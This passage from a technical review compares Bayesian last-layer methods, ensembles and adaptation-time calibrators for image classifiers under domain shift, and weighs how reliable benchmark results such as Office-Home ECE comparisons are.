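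Suppose the training images fix the logit at 3 at one point in feature space, the prior variance is 20, and the influence of that point fades over a distance of about 1. A standard Gaussian process then gives these values at a distance $d$ from the point:

| Distance | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 83% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 12.6 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 53% |

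This works only if images that look different also have different features. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, since a network can reach high accuracy by mapping all dogs, and anything that shares a few cues with them, to nearly the same point. SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), therefore replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input. If the correction can stretch distances only by a factor below 1, the block cannot map two different inputs to the same output.

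SNGP needs only one network and one pass per image, plus a little extra computation for the variance. Developers cannot add it to a finished network, as they can with Laplace. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) count the changes SNGP requires to the architecture as a drawback.

A follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), argues that distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary are equally important signs of uncertainty, and that SNGP's predictions combine the two. Distance from the training data is a sign of error only if errors become more common as that distance grows, which density-aware calibration also assumes.

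### Calibration before any shift

Harrison and colleagues compared these methods using a 28-layer wide residual network. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the table shows calibration only on the source domain.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.8% | 0.183 | 10.7% | 0.941 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.0% | 0.133 | 21.0% | 1.048 |
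| Variational, trained jointly | 2.2% | 0.160 | 4.0% | 0.913 |
| Variational, added afterwards | 2.4% | 0.176 | 6.3% | 0.831 |
| SNGP | 1.7% | 0.149 | 3.0% | 0.761 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.1% | 0.124 | 4.1% | 0.674 |

The Laplace approximation had the lowest ECE in this table on CIFAR-10 and the highest on CIFAR-100, where its ECE of 21.0% was double the ordinary network's. Overconfidence alone cannot explain this, because it cannot push ECE above the network's error rate, which was 19.6%. Averaging probably lowered the network's confidence too far, and a smaller prior variance might have prevented this. The variational layer was less sensitive to the dataset, but SNGP had lower ECE and NLL than it did on both datasets, and the ensemble had the lowest NLL on both.

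### Why the variance can stay low on a new domain

The outline feature was a favourable case because the sketch activated a feature that the photographs never did. But nothing in training on photographs would lead a network to develop a feature for ink outlines. It may represent a sketch of a wolf through the features it learnt for pointed ears and a long muzzle, with values typical of photographs of dogs. The formula for $v(x)$ contains only the features and $\Sigma$, so the sketch then gets the same variance and confidence as a photograph of a dog with those feature values.

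Some of Daxberger and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested CIFAR-10-trained networks on images from other datasets, and measured the average confidence and how often a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen image from another dataset.

| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | Familiar image ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 92.1% |
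| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Last-layer Laplace, full covariance | 55.7% | 92.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4% | 94.0% |

The full-covariance version lowered confidence on unfamiliar images by 20 percentage points but separated them from familiar ones barely better than the ordinary network did, so it must have lowered confidence on many familiar images too. The ensemble lowered confidence less but separated the two groups better. Its members have different features, so they can disagree about an image that a single member would classify as a dog. This experiment tests whether a method recognises unfamiliar images and does not measure calibration, because those images may not belong to any of the network's classes.

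In the one-feature example of dogs and cats, the network's logit for an image was $4h$. On sketches whose spread had doubled, the correct logit was $h$, so a sketch at $h = 2$ should get 88% confidence. Each source photograph adds about 0.0054 to the curvature on average, so more source data makes the posterior variance smaller. The table assumes a prior variance of 10 and a fitted weight of 4 in every case.

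| Source photographs | Variance of the weight | Confidence at $h = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 99.96% |

The Bayesian network's confidence on the sketch happens to be nearly right with 10 photographs, but with 1,000 it is almost the same as the ordinary network's. A weaker prior would not help, because with 1,000 photographs the variance cannot exceed 0.19 for any $\gamma^2$. The posterior is narrow because the photographs show very precisely how the feature relates to the label in photographs, but it cannot represent a different relation in sketches.

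A posterior based on source images alone cannot contain information about target labels, so the method, like density-aware calibration, does not detect changes in class frequencies or grading rules.

### What the theory guarantees

The best-known theoretical argument for last-layer methods is about inputs very far from the data. Networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, are piecewise linear. If someone multiplies every pixel of an image by a growing number $\delta$, the logit eventually grows in proportion to $\delta$, and an ordinary network's confidence approaches 100%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove in *Being Bayesian* that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to stop this, because the logit's standard deviation also grows in proportion to $\delta$. Ignoring bias terms, the confidence approaches

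$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|\mu|}{\sqrt{\pi v/8}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and variance at the original image. This limit is below 100%, but it can be very close to it. An image with a logit of 3 and a variance of 1 starts at 93% confidence, and its confidence rises to 99.2% as $\delta$ grows. With a variance of 20, it rises only from 73% to 74%.

The theorem covers only networks with two classes, although Kristiadi and colleagues also report good experimental results with more. It also covers only one kind of distance from the training data, the kind produced by multiplying an input by a huge number. Going from photographs to sketches does not scale the pixels this way, and pixel values in real images have a fixed maximum, so the limit may never apply. The theorem also does not relate confidence to accuracy, so a classifier can satisfy it and still be 99% confident on a domain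 where it is right 60% of the time.

A more complete Bayesian treatment does not necessarily do better either. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied networks with a distribution over all their weights. They approximated the posterior closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a 20-layer Bayesian network was over 5 points more accurate than the same design trained normally. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the normal network. A smaller Bayesian convolutional network trained on handwritten digits was also nearly 20 points less accurate than its normally trained equivalent when tested on house numbers.

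"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging Under Covariate Shift" traces the poor accuracy of Bayesian neural networks on shifted images to input patterns that never vary in training. The corner pixels of the handwritten digits are always black, with a value of zero, so the weights attached to them don't affect the training predictions. Weight decay drives these weights to zero in ordinary training, but a faithful posterior leaves them as random draws from the prior. When noise or fog brightens the corners, each sampled network multiplies the new pixel values by these random weights, and the result affects its later layers. Any linear dependence among the input pixels can have the same effect. One remedy the paper proposes is a prior that gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions the training images do not cover.

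This result undermines the assumption that a better approximation to the posterior must give better predictions on a new domain, but it isn't direct evidence against last-layer methods. Izmailov and colleagues explain that many cruder approximations avoid the problem, and a last-layer method keeps the trained values of all the earlier weights. The outline feature plays the same role in the last layer as a dead pixel does in the first. Its random weight acts directly on the logit and, with two classes, only lowers confidence, whereas random weights in the first layer corrupt the features and reduce accuracy.

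### Guiding adaptation with the posterior

A last-layer posterior can also help a network adapt. SHOT, the source-free method described earlier, rewards confident predictions on every target image, including those that the source model gets wrong. Roy, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-guided Source-free Domain Adaptation*, use the posterior to reduce the influence of uncertain images. Their method, U-SFAN, works as follows:

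1. Train a source model as usual, then compute a last-layer Laplace approximation from the source images. After this step the source images are no longer needed.
2. For each target image, sample the last layer's weights many times, average the predictions, and compute the entropy $H$ of the average.
3. Multiply the image's entropy loss by $e^{-H}$, and update the feature layers while the last layer and its posterior stay fixed.

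With two classes, an image with a logit of 3 gets a weight of 0.83 if the logit has no variance and 0.56 if its variance is 20. With $K$ classes, the weight cannot fall below $1/K$, which is 0.5 for two classes and about 0.015 for Office-Home's 65. SHOT's term that encourages varied predictions is kept but not weighted.

On toy data with a strong shift, unweighted adaptation swapped the regions of two classes, because most points of one class had started on the wrong side of the boundary. Weighted adaptation found the right boundaries. The table gives accuracy on real images. The baseline there is SHOT without its pseudo-labels.

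| Dataset | SHOT without pseudo-labels | U-SFAN |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| VisDA-2017 | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| DomainNet | 22.0% | 26.1% |

The gain was largest on DomainNet, which has the hardest shifts, though accuracy fell slightly when quick drawings were the source. To separate the effect of the posterior from that of the weighting, Roy and colleagues also computed weights from the ordinary network's entropy, with no Bayesian averaging. This alone raised accuracy on Office-Home to 71.2%, so the posterior accounts for about half of the 1.3-point gain there. They report no such comparison for DomainNet, where simple weighting might also explain much of the gain. When they added SHOT's pseudo-labels to both methods, the advantage on Office-Home nearly disappeared (71.9% against 71.8%).

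These results measure accuracy, and Roy and colleagues give no ECE or Brier scores. Their closest evidence on calibration is a comparison of prediction entropies after adapting from CIFAR to STL, a similar set of photographs. U-SFAN made fewer wrong predictions with very low entropy than the unweighted method did, which suggests that it was less overconfident when wrong.

The weights depend on the posterior variance, so they fail on the same images. A wolf sketch whose features fall among the dog features has low variance, so it gets nearly full weight, and adaptation makes the model more confident that it is a dog. The posterior also stays fixed while the feature layers change. If adaptation moves a doubtful image into a region that the source images covered well, its variance falls and its weight rises, whether or not the image has moved to the right class.

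## How the three approaches compare in experiments

Some studies compare Bayesian networks with source-only ones, and others compare adapted networks with unadapted ones. The studies use different datasets, networks and measures, so comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons across studies.

### Last-layer Laplace on hospital and satellite images

Daxberger and colleagues tested the last-layer Laplace approximation on five WILDS datasets, two of which involve image classification. These are Camelyon17, the tissue patches from five hospitals, and FMoW, satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. FMoW's test images come from different years than its training images.

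The experiments used 121-layer convolutional networks that Koh and colleagues had already trained, with ten random seeds for Camelyon17 and three for FMoW. They compared the NLL and ECE of the uncorrected networks with those of temperature-scaled networks, networks with a Bayesian last layer (Laplace), and deep ensembles. On the shifted images, the Laplace networks were clearly better calibrated than the uncorrected ones, and about as well calibrated as the temperature-scaled networks and the ensembles.

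Laplace adjusts each image's confidence separately, yet it only ties with temperature scaling, which uses one temperature for all images. This suggests that the variance probably contains little information about which shifted images the network gets wrong. The tie with ensembles matters more in practice, because Laplace needs only one network. In timing tests, it added almost no time to training or prediction, while ensembles and two other Bayesian methods took two to five times as long as an ordinary network.

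Laplace did better on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, where a version with a full covariance matrix gave the best results, ahead of an ensemble of five networks, though its calibration on clean photographs was slightly worse. But Daxberger and colleagues picked this version because it was the most robust to shift of the many they tried, and a developer with only source images could not have chosen it that way.

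### A wider range of Bayesian methods

Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1, a set of cell images in 1,139 classes. Besides last-layer Laplace, they tried a variational last layer with a separate variance for each weight, and two methods that are not limited to the last layer. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results of many passes. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training.

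Laplace's results varied a lot between datasets. On the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam, it was the best calibrated of the single networks. On FMoW and RxRx1, it tended to be overconfident and was significantly less accurate than the other methods. Seligmann and colleagues averaged over random samples of the weights, but drawing more samples recovered little of the lost accuracy.

One possible reason is that the logit variance differs between classes. If the training images determine a class's weights poorly, its logit will be very large in some samples of those weights. With hundreds of competing classes, a few such samples can raise that class's average probability above that of the class with the highest mean logit.

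The variational last layer was better calibrated than MC dropout and SWAG on iWildCam and FMoW, but much less accurate than the non-variational methods on RxRx1.

Ensembles did best overall. Seligmann and colleagues combined several networks of each Bayesian type, and these ensembles were more accurate than any single network, even though all the members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their last layers. The ensembles were generally better calibrated too, but averaging could make them underconfident, as it did for an ensemble of Laplace networks on iWildCam. In the paper's plotted examples, that ensemble's ECE was 5.0%, compared with 4.6% for one ordinary network.

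Batch normalisation usually standardises a network's features with averages and spreads stored during training. When Seligmann and colleagues computed these statistics from each batch of test images instead, the accuracy gap between the old and new hospitals in Camelyon17 disappeared and calibration improved. They therefore left Camelyon17 out of the main comparison.

Computing the statistics in this way is a simple form of adaptation, because the prediction for one target image depends on other unlabelled target images. Seligmann and colleagues never used stored statistics in their networks, so their baselines with batch normalisation were not strictly source-only. The finding also suggests that, in the earlier Camelyon17 results, Laplace may have been compensating for an error that a change in normalisation would have removed.

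### Accuracy and calibration on corrupted photographs

For CIFAR-10-C, Seligmann and colleagues reported accuracy, ECE and NLL, so readers can separate effects on accuracy from effects on calibration. They trained 20-layer residual networks from scratch, without batch normalisation. The table shows ECE on uncorrupted images and all three measures at corruption level 3 of 5.

| Method | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted NLL |
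|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 4.5% | 80.5% | 12.8% | 0.863 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4.0% | 80.4% | 12.0% | 0.839 |
| MC dropout | 0.8% | 77.7% | 4.7% | 0.733 |
| SWAG | 4.2% | 80.6% | 3.2% | 0.593 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.0% | 83.8% | 2.7% | 0.518 |
| Ensemble of Laplace networks | 1.2% | 85.0% | 2.6% | 0.498 |

The ordinary network was about 93% confident on the corrupted photographs, and Laplace lowered that by only one percentage point, although it had produced strong results on corrupted CIFAR-10 in the study by Daxberger and colleagues. One likely reason is that Seligmann and colleagues used a diagonal covariance matrix, a simplification that had performed much worse in the earlier study. The quality of the approximation and the choice of prior variance seem to matter at least as much as using a Bayesian last layer.

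The other methods in the table lowered ECE in different ways. The deep ensemble was 3.3 points more accurate than the ordinary network, and its mean confidence was about 7 points lower. MC dropout lost nearly 3 points of accuracy, but its confidence fell by much more. SWAG was almost as accurate as the ordinary network. It was already underconfident on clean photographs and stayed slightly underconfident on corrupted ones, so its low ECE on the corrupted photographs may partly reflect errors cancelling out, as Hekler and colleagues observed in newer networks.

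### Making more of the network Bayesian

A last-layer method might do poorly under shift because it leaves all the other weights fixed. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) tested whether putting a distribution over every weight works better and found no consistent advantage.

They also prove that a sufficiently wide network needs only a few random quantities to represent any continuous relation between inputs and a distribution of outputs, as long as some randomness enters before the last layer. A random last layer alone is generally not enough when the output is a number, such as a price. Classification is an exception, because even a network with no random weights can in principle output the correct class probabilities. So a last-layer method for classifying images is limited by what the network learns, not by too little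 randomness.

For their Laplace experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a 16-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds. They compared a posterior over all the weights with one over just the first and last layers. The smaller posterior covered 900 times fewer weights but had a slightly lower NLL on clean and corrupted images. With SWAG, a posterior over only the first layer and first block of layers also beat the full one.

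These results support making part of a network Bayesian, but they provide little evidence about doing so for the last layer alone. The closest evidence comes from 28-layer variational networks tested on clean photographs with three seeds.

| Weights with a distribution | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 0.187 | 79.3% | 0.862 |
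| All | 94.7% | 0.214 | 77.7% | 0.944 |
| Last layer | 95.6% | 0.189 | 78.9% | 0.933 |
| Last layer and last block | 95.6% | 0.168 | 79.0% | 0.834 |

On CIFAR-100, the network with a Bayesian last layer had a worse NLL than the ordinary network. Extending the distribution to the last block of layers reduced NLL by about 0.1 but barely changed accuracy, so the improvement must have come mostly from better probabilities. This suggests that letting some of the features vary can help, at least on source-domain images.

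Sharma and colleagues also questioned Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate available approximation of a full posterior. They examined CIFAR-10 samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released after an extremely large computation. Three separate runs agreed on the predicted class for about 90% of clean photographs but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. When Sharma and colleagues resampled a single run to imitate chance variation, agreement stayed above 94%, so the runs had explored different parts of the posterior. Incomplete sampling may therefore partly explain poor results from supposedly near-exact Bayesian networks on corrupted photographs.

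### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a source-fitted temperature and a Bayesian head on newer pretrained networks. Of the 16 image encoders, which turn pictures into features, eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven were pretrained on everyday photographs, and one had random filters. They froze the encoders, trained a linear last layer for each of four classification datasets, and then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five severities.

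On clean images, the satellite encoders and the other pretrained encoders were both about 84% accurate, and each group had an average ECE below 4%. At cloud severity 3, average accuracy over all 16 encoders was 34%, and average ECE rose to 40.0% for the satellite encoders and 24.1% for the others. Temperature scaling, with each temperature fitted on 400 clean images, raised these ECE averages to 40.3% and 25.1%.

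These averages combine large effects in opposite directions. Prithvi, a satellite encoder, and Swin-Tiny, pretrained on photographs, had almost the same ECE on clean images (6.2% and 6.4%). At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE by 6.6 points and raised Swin-Tiny's by 6.9. Prithvi was probably overconfident on clean images and needed a temperature above 1, while Swin-Tiny was probably underconfident and needed one below 1. Prithvi's Brier score also fell, by 0.089, and Swin-Tiny's rose by 0.023; with temperature scaling, such changes are entirely due to calibration.

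Lehmann and colleagues also averaged five linear layers trained on the same frozen features. At cloud severity 3, this lowered ECE by an average of about 4 points for the satellite encoders and less than 1 point for those pretrained on photographs. Averaging may not explain the whole change, because they trained the ensemble members with a different algorithm than they used for the single linear layer.

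Replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process had a larger effect. Under severe cloud, it roughly halved both ECE and the signed error (mean confidence minus accuracy) at similar accuracy, but on clean images it tripled ECE, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

This Gaussian process was closer to a Bayesian linear layer than to the distance-based head described earlier. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a kernel whose influence fades with distance, but it gave unstable results for several encoders, so they switched to a linear one. A linear layer $f(h) = w \cdot h$ with prior $w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2 I)$ has

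$$\text{Cov}\bigl(f(h), f(h')\bigr) = h^\top\,\text{Cov}(w)\,h' = \gamma^2\, h \cdot h'$$

which is exactly a linear kernel. Like any Bayesian linear layer, it can lower confidence only through the variance.

The higher ECE on clean images suggests that the head worked partly by lowering confidence on all images. Raising the temperature would also do that, so a useful further test would be to compare the Gaussian process with a linear layer whose temperature gives the same confidence on clean images. Whether the head improves calibration overall depends on how many images are cloudy. At the highest cloud severity, ECE averaged about 50% over the 16 encoders, so halving it removes about 25 points, while ECE on clean images rises by 7 points. Average ECE would improve if more than about 22% of the images were that cloudy and the rest were clean.

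The features may also limit what any last layer can do. Lehmann and colleagues measured how similar the features of clean and corrupted images were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity averaged 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for those pretrained on photographs. On images whose features had changed a lot, the satellite encoders also made confident mistakes more often than the photograph encoders did. If cloud hides the evidence for the right class without changing the features much, a linear Bayesian layer's variance will not rise much either. But the link between feature similarity and these mistakes is a correlation across 15 encoders, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had features that changed little yet made the fewest such mistakes.

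Lower average confidence is also not enough to help a human reviewer. When Lehmann and colleagues removed the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence under severe cloud, the models with ordinary linear layers gained almost no accuracy. Handing those images to a reviewer would have left nearly the same error rate among the rest.

### Dropout and ensembles on adapted models

MC dropout and ensembles, though not last-layer methods, show how averaging over different networks can affect an adapted model. When Wang and colleagues applied MC dropout to adapted models, ECE was still 19.6%, and accuracy fell from 68.3% to 66.7%. If confidence had stayed the same, this drop in accuracy would have raised ECE by 1.6 points in uniformly overconfident models.

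Hu and colleagues used ensembles as a baseline for PseudoCal. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested dropout and ensembles on adapted models, and also included unadapted ones. Its task is segmentation, which is related to image classification but not the same. In one experiment, the source images come from a video game and the target images from real streets. The table shows results with the adaptation method DAFormer, in which a slowly updated copy of the network provides pseudo-labels for target pixels. All three measures give rare classes, such as bicycles, the same weight as common ones, such as road.

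| Model | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 21.0% | 1.72 | 0.626 |
| Adapted | 12.6% | 0.91 | 0.346 |
| Adapted, MC dropout | 10.4% | 0.78 | 0.334 |
| Adapted, source temperature | 10.3% | 0.80 | 0.333 |
| Adapted, ensemble | 9.1% | 0.73 | 0.321 |
| Adapted, PseudoCal | 8.2% | 0.74 | 0.324 |
| Adapted, DA-Cal | 5.8% | 0.63 | 0.255 |
| Trained on labelled target images | 6.3% | 0.58 | 0.231 |

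Adaptation substantially lowered ECE and the Brier score in all 16 comparisons that Li and colleagues report, 12 on street scenes and four on microscope images of brain tissue. Wang and colleagues found that adaptation raised ECE in classification. The difference could come from the task, the adaptation method, or larger gains in accuracy.

Most of the improvement in the Brier score probably came from better predictions rather than better calibration. If every pixel's confidence were too high by the ECE, and the excess should have gone to one other class, the calibration term would fall by 0.056, from 2 × 0.21² = 0.088 before adaptation to 2 × 0.126² = 0.032 after it. The Brier score fell by 0.28, five times as much. The true calibration terms could be larger, because the gap between confidence and accuracy varies from pixel to pixel.

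In the transfer from rat to human brain tissue, an adaptation method called CAFA reduced ECE from 20.7% to 14.0% and the Brier score from 0.620 to 0.290, but raised NLL from 0.83 to 1.40. The adapted network probably assigned probabilities close to 1 to some of its remaining wrong predictions. A temperature fitted on source data lowered NLL to 0.51, which is consistent with this explanation.

Ensembles and PseudoCal performed about equally well on the street scenes. PseudoCal had the lower ECE in eight of 12 comparisons, while the ensemble had the lower Brier score in eight. An ensemble can correct some predictions as well as lower confidence, unlike PseudoCal, which uses a single temperature that changes only confidence. MC dropout did about as well as a source-fitted temperature, which takes much less computation to use.

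DA-Cal had the lowest ECE in every comparison of methods for adapted models. It trains a small second network to set a temperature for each pixel, and uses the corrected probabilities as extra pseudo-labels during adaptation. Li and colleagues got the idea from an experiment in which they replaced hard pseudo-labels (one class per pixel) with soft ones (a probability for every class). This lowered ECE from 12.6% to 8.6%, but it also lowered segmentation quality from 68.3 to 61.3 on a 100-point scale that measures the overlap between predicted and true regions. They argue that hard and soft labels would be equivalent on average for a perfectly calibrated network, so the loss of quality must be due to poor calibration.

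This argument does not hold for the labels DA-Cal uses. Suppose a calibrated network gives each pixel in a group a 60% probability of being road and 40% of being pavement. The hard label is "road" for every pixel, so training on it pushes confidence towards 100%, while training on the soft label keeps it at 60%. The two labels would have the same effect on average only if the network drew each hard label at random, choosing "road" 60% of the time. However, DA-Cal's results don't depend on this argument. Segmentation quality rose slightly, to 69.4.

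### Who was compared with whom

None of these studies compares a last-layer Bayesian classifier with an adapted one on ECE and the Brier score for the same image classification tasks. Combining their results does not establish whether an adapted network with PseudoCal is better calibrated than a Laplace network. Laplace matched temperature scaling on source-only networks, and PseudoCal often beat a source-fitted temperature on adapted ones, but the two sets of networks differ in accuracy and logit size, which both affect how much temperature scaling can improve calibration.

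The table separates changes in accuracy from changes in calibration. A dash means that the comparison used only other measures.

| Study and data | Comparison | Accuracy | Calibration or probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daxberger and colleagues, WILDS | Last-layer Laplace against temperature scaling and ensembles | – | Similar ECE and NLL |
| Seligmann and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | Last-layer Laplace against ordinary network | 80.4% against 80.5% | ECE 12.0% against 12.8% |
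| Seligmann and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | Deep ensemble against ordinary network | 83.8% against 80.5% | ECE 2.7% against 12.8% |
| Sharma and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | Laplace on first and last layers against all layers | – | Slightly lower NLL |
| Lehmann and colleagues, severe cloud | Gaussian process against linear layer | Similar | ECE about halved, but tripled on clean images |
| Wang and colleagues, Office-Home | Adapted against source-only | Higher | Higher ECE |
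| Li and colleagues, street scenes | DAFormer against unadapted | Higher | ECE 12.6% against 21.0% |
| Li and colleagues, street scenes | PseudoCal against source temperature, both with DAFormer | Unchanged | ECE 8.2% against 10.3% |

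## What the standard benchmarks do and do not establish

Two research groups tested the same calibrators with the same adaptation method (CDAN), dataset (Office-Home) and network design, but they disagree about which calibrator is better. Wang and colleagues report an average ECE of 26.8% without correction, 16.8% with the source temperature and 13.5% with TransCal, their own method of fitting a temperature on reweighted source images. Hu and colleagues report 14.6% without correction, 7.9% with the source temperature and 11.3% with TransCal.

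### The conflict over CDAN

Hu and colleagues averaged over all 12 Office-Home tasks, while the averages in Wang and colleagues' main results leave out the three tasks that use product pictures as the source domain. Wang and colleagues report those three in their appendix, where they also repeat the results for the three that use photographs as the source.

The repeated tasks reveal an apparent copying error in the main table. In several rows, the last three entries seem to have moved one column to the left, with the average over all 12 tasks filling the gap. For the task from photographs to product pictures, the appendix gives TransCal an ECE of 4.5%, but the main table gives 15.6%, which is the 12-task average. This makes TransCal look worse than no correction (14.5%) on that task. The averages below use the appendix values.

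| Calibration | Wang and colleagues, nine tasks | Wang and colleagues, 12 tasks | Hu and colleagues, same nine tasks | Hu and colleagues, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 27.9% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Source temperature | 16.4% | 18.1% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| TransCal | 12.7% | 15.6% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Oracle temperature | 6.2% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Neither the choice of tasks nor the slip explains the conflict, because one group found that TransCal beats the source temperature in both sets of tasks and the other found that it does worse in both.

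The networks themselves differed in confidence, although their accuracies agree to within about 3 points on each task. From art to clipart, the CDAN network of Wang and colleagues had 49% accuracy and a mean confidence of about 90%, while that of Hu and colleagues had 48% accuracy and a mean confidence of about 73%. Both confidence figures are the sum of accuracy and ECE, which assumes, as before, that the networks are overconfident throughout.

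Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the source images and kept 20% for calibration. A different split could shift accuracy a little but is unlikely to change confidence by 17 points. Neither group seems to have calibrated on images the network had trained on. A network fits nearly all of its training images, so a temperature fitted on them would be too low to help, yet the source temperature removed more than a third of the ECE in both papers. The most likely cause is therefore the training procedure, such as its length, learning rate or weight decay. Hu and colleagues say only that they ran the official code until convergence.

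A network's initial overconfidence also seems to affect which calibrator works best. Hu and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on Office-Home, including SAFN, which adapts a network by enlarging its features.

| Adaptation method | No correction | Source temperature | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATDOC | 11.8% | 7.7% | 14.7% |
| CDAN | 14.6% | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| MCC | 14.8% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| MCD | 16.9% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
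| SAFN | 17.4% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| BNM | 26.8% | 19.4% | 14.8% |

TransCal does worst for the least overconfident method and best, relative to the source temperature, for the most overconfident one. BNM starts from the same ECE as the CDAN networks of Wang and colleagues, and in that case both groups found TransCal better. The contrast is sharper on DomainNet, where TransCal lowered BNM's ECE from 24.3% to 5.9% but raised the ECE of the four methods that started below 10% to between 21% and 24%. A plausible explanation is that TransCal set high temperatures almost regardless of the network, which would suit a very overconfident network but leave a less overconfident one underconfident.

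This explanation must be incomplete. The networks of Penso and Goldberger were also very overconfident, yet TransCal gave their CDAN variant temperatures that were too low, so the domain classifier or some other implementation detail must also matter. The figures of Hu and colleagues also come from a 2023 preprint. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 conference version with a new title, and where the results differ, those in the conference version should take precedence.

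Taken together, the three sets of results suggest that differences in both training and implementation caused the reversal.

 

### Tasks, images and training runs

Office-Home's 12 tasks come from only four domains (art, clipart, product pictures and photographs), so three tasks share each set of target images. In the results of Hu and colleagues for both CDAN and ATDOC, TransCal beats the source temperature on the three tasks that target clipart and does worse on the other nine. These 12 results therefore carry little more information than four would. If two calibrators were equally good and all 12 tasks were independent, one of them would win every task by chance once in 2,048 experiments. With four independent tasks, one of them would win every task once in eight experiments.

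Tasks and classes also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues left out two Office-31 tasks because they were too easy. Hu and colleagues used 126 of DomainNet's classes and seven transfers among four domains, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues kept all 345 classes and always used photographs as the source domain. The DomainNet ECEs in the last two papers are therefore not comparable.

The number of target images limits how precisely researchers can measure ECE. Suppose a network's accuracy is near 70% in every bin, and they use 15 bins of equal size. The table shows where 95% of measurements would fall.

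| Target images | Images per bin | Error in one bin's accuracy | Error in ECE if every bin is overconfident | Measured ECE if calibration is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33 | ±16 points | ±4.0 points | 3.9% to 8.8% |
| 2,400 | 160 | ±7 points | ±1.8 points | 1.8% to 4.0% |
| 4,400 | 293 | ±5 points | ±1.4 points | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| 55,000 | 3,667 | ±1.5 points | ±0.4 points | 0.4% to 0.8% |

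Office-31's smallest domain has about 500 images, Office-Home's art domain about 2,400, its other domains about 4,400 each, and VisDA-2017's first target about 55,000. With 500 images, the true ECE could be anywhere from 6% to 14% when the measured value is 10%, and even a perfectly calibrated network could have a measured ECE of 6%. On Office-Home, the oracle temperature's ECE of 2% to 3% is close to the lowest measured value that can be expected.

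Comparisons between two temperatures on the same images are much more precise. If the network is overconfident in every bin at both temperatures, accuracy cancels out and the difference in ECE equals the difference in mean confidence, which can be computed without labels. The ranges in the table matter more for claims about how well calibrated a network is, and for comparisons between different networks.

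Retraining the network adds further variation, which more test images cannot reduce. Wang and colleagues compared versions of TransCal with different control variates on networks adapted from art to clipart with MDD. Three versions had average ECEs between 13.6% and 13.9%, each with a standard deviation of more than 4 points over ten runs, so the results on this task do not establish which version is best. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the average of ten runs is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, and the average of five runs by more than 5.

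Dong and colleagues also report standard deviations over ten runs. For a 40-layer network trained on other digits and tested on house numbers, ECE averaged 77.2% with a source temperature and 72.9% with TransCal. Given the spread between runs, that 4.3-point difference is uncertain by about 6 points, so it may be due to chance. Their expectation consistency loss reduced ECE to 38.4%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

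### What an average can hide

With PseudoCal, ATDOC had an average ECE of 4.1% on Office-Home, compared with 7.7% with the source temperature. PseudoCal's advantage is less clear in the results for individual target domains.

| Target domain | Source temperature | PseudoCal |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Clipart | 17.5% | 2.9% |
| Product pictures | 4.0% | 5.8% |
| Photographs | 3.0% | 5.1% |

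Most of PseudoCal's advantage over the source temperature comes from clipart, and it was worse on half of the domains, including product pictures. Averages over adaptation methods can mislead in the same way. When some source classes were missing from the target, TransCal lowered ECE on average over three methods, but raised it from 11.1% to 20.9% for PADA, a method designed for missing classes.

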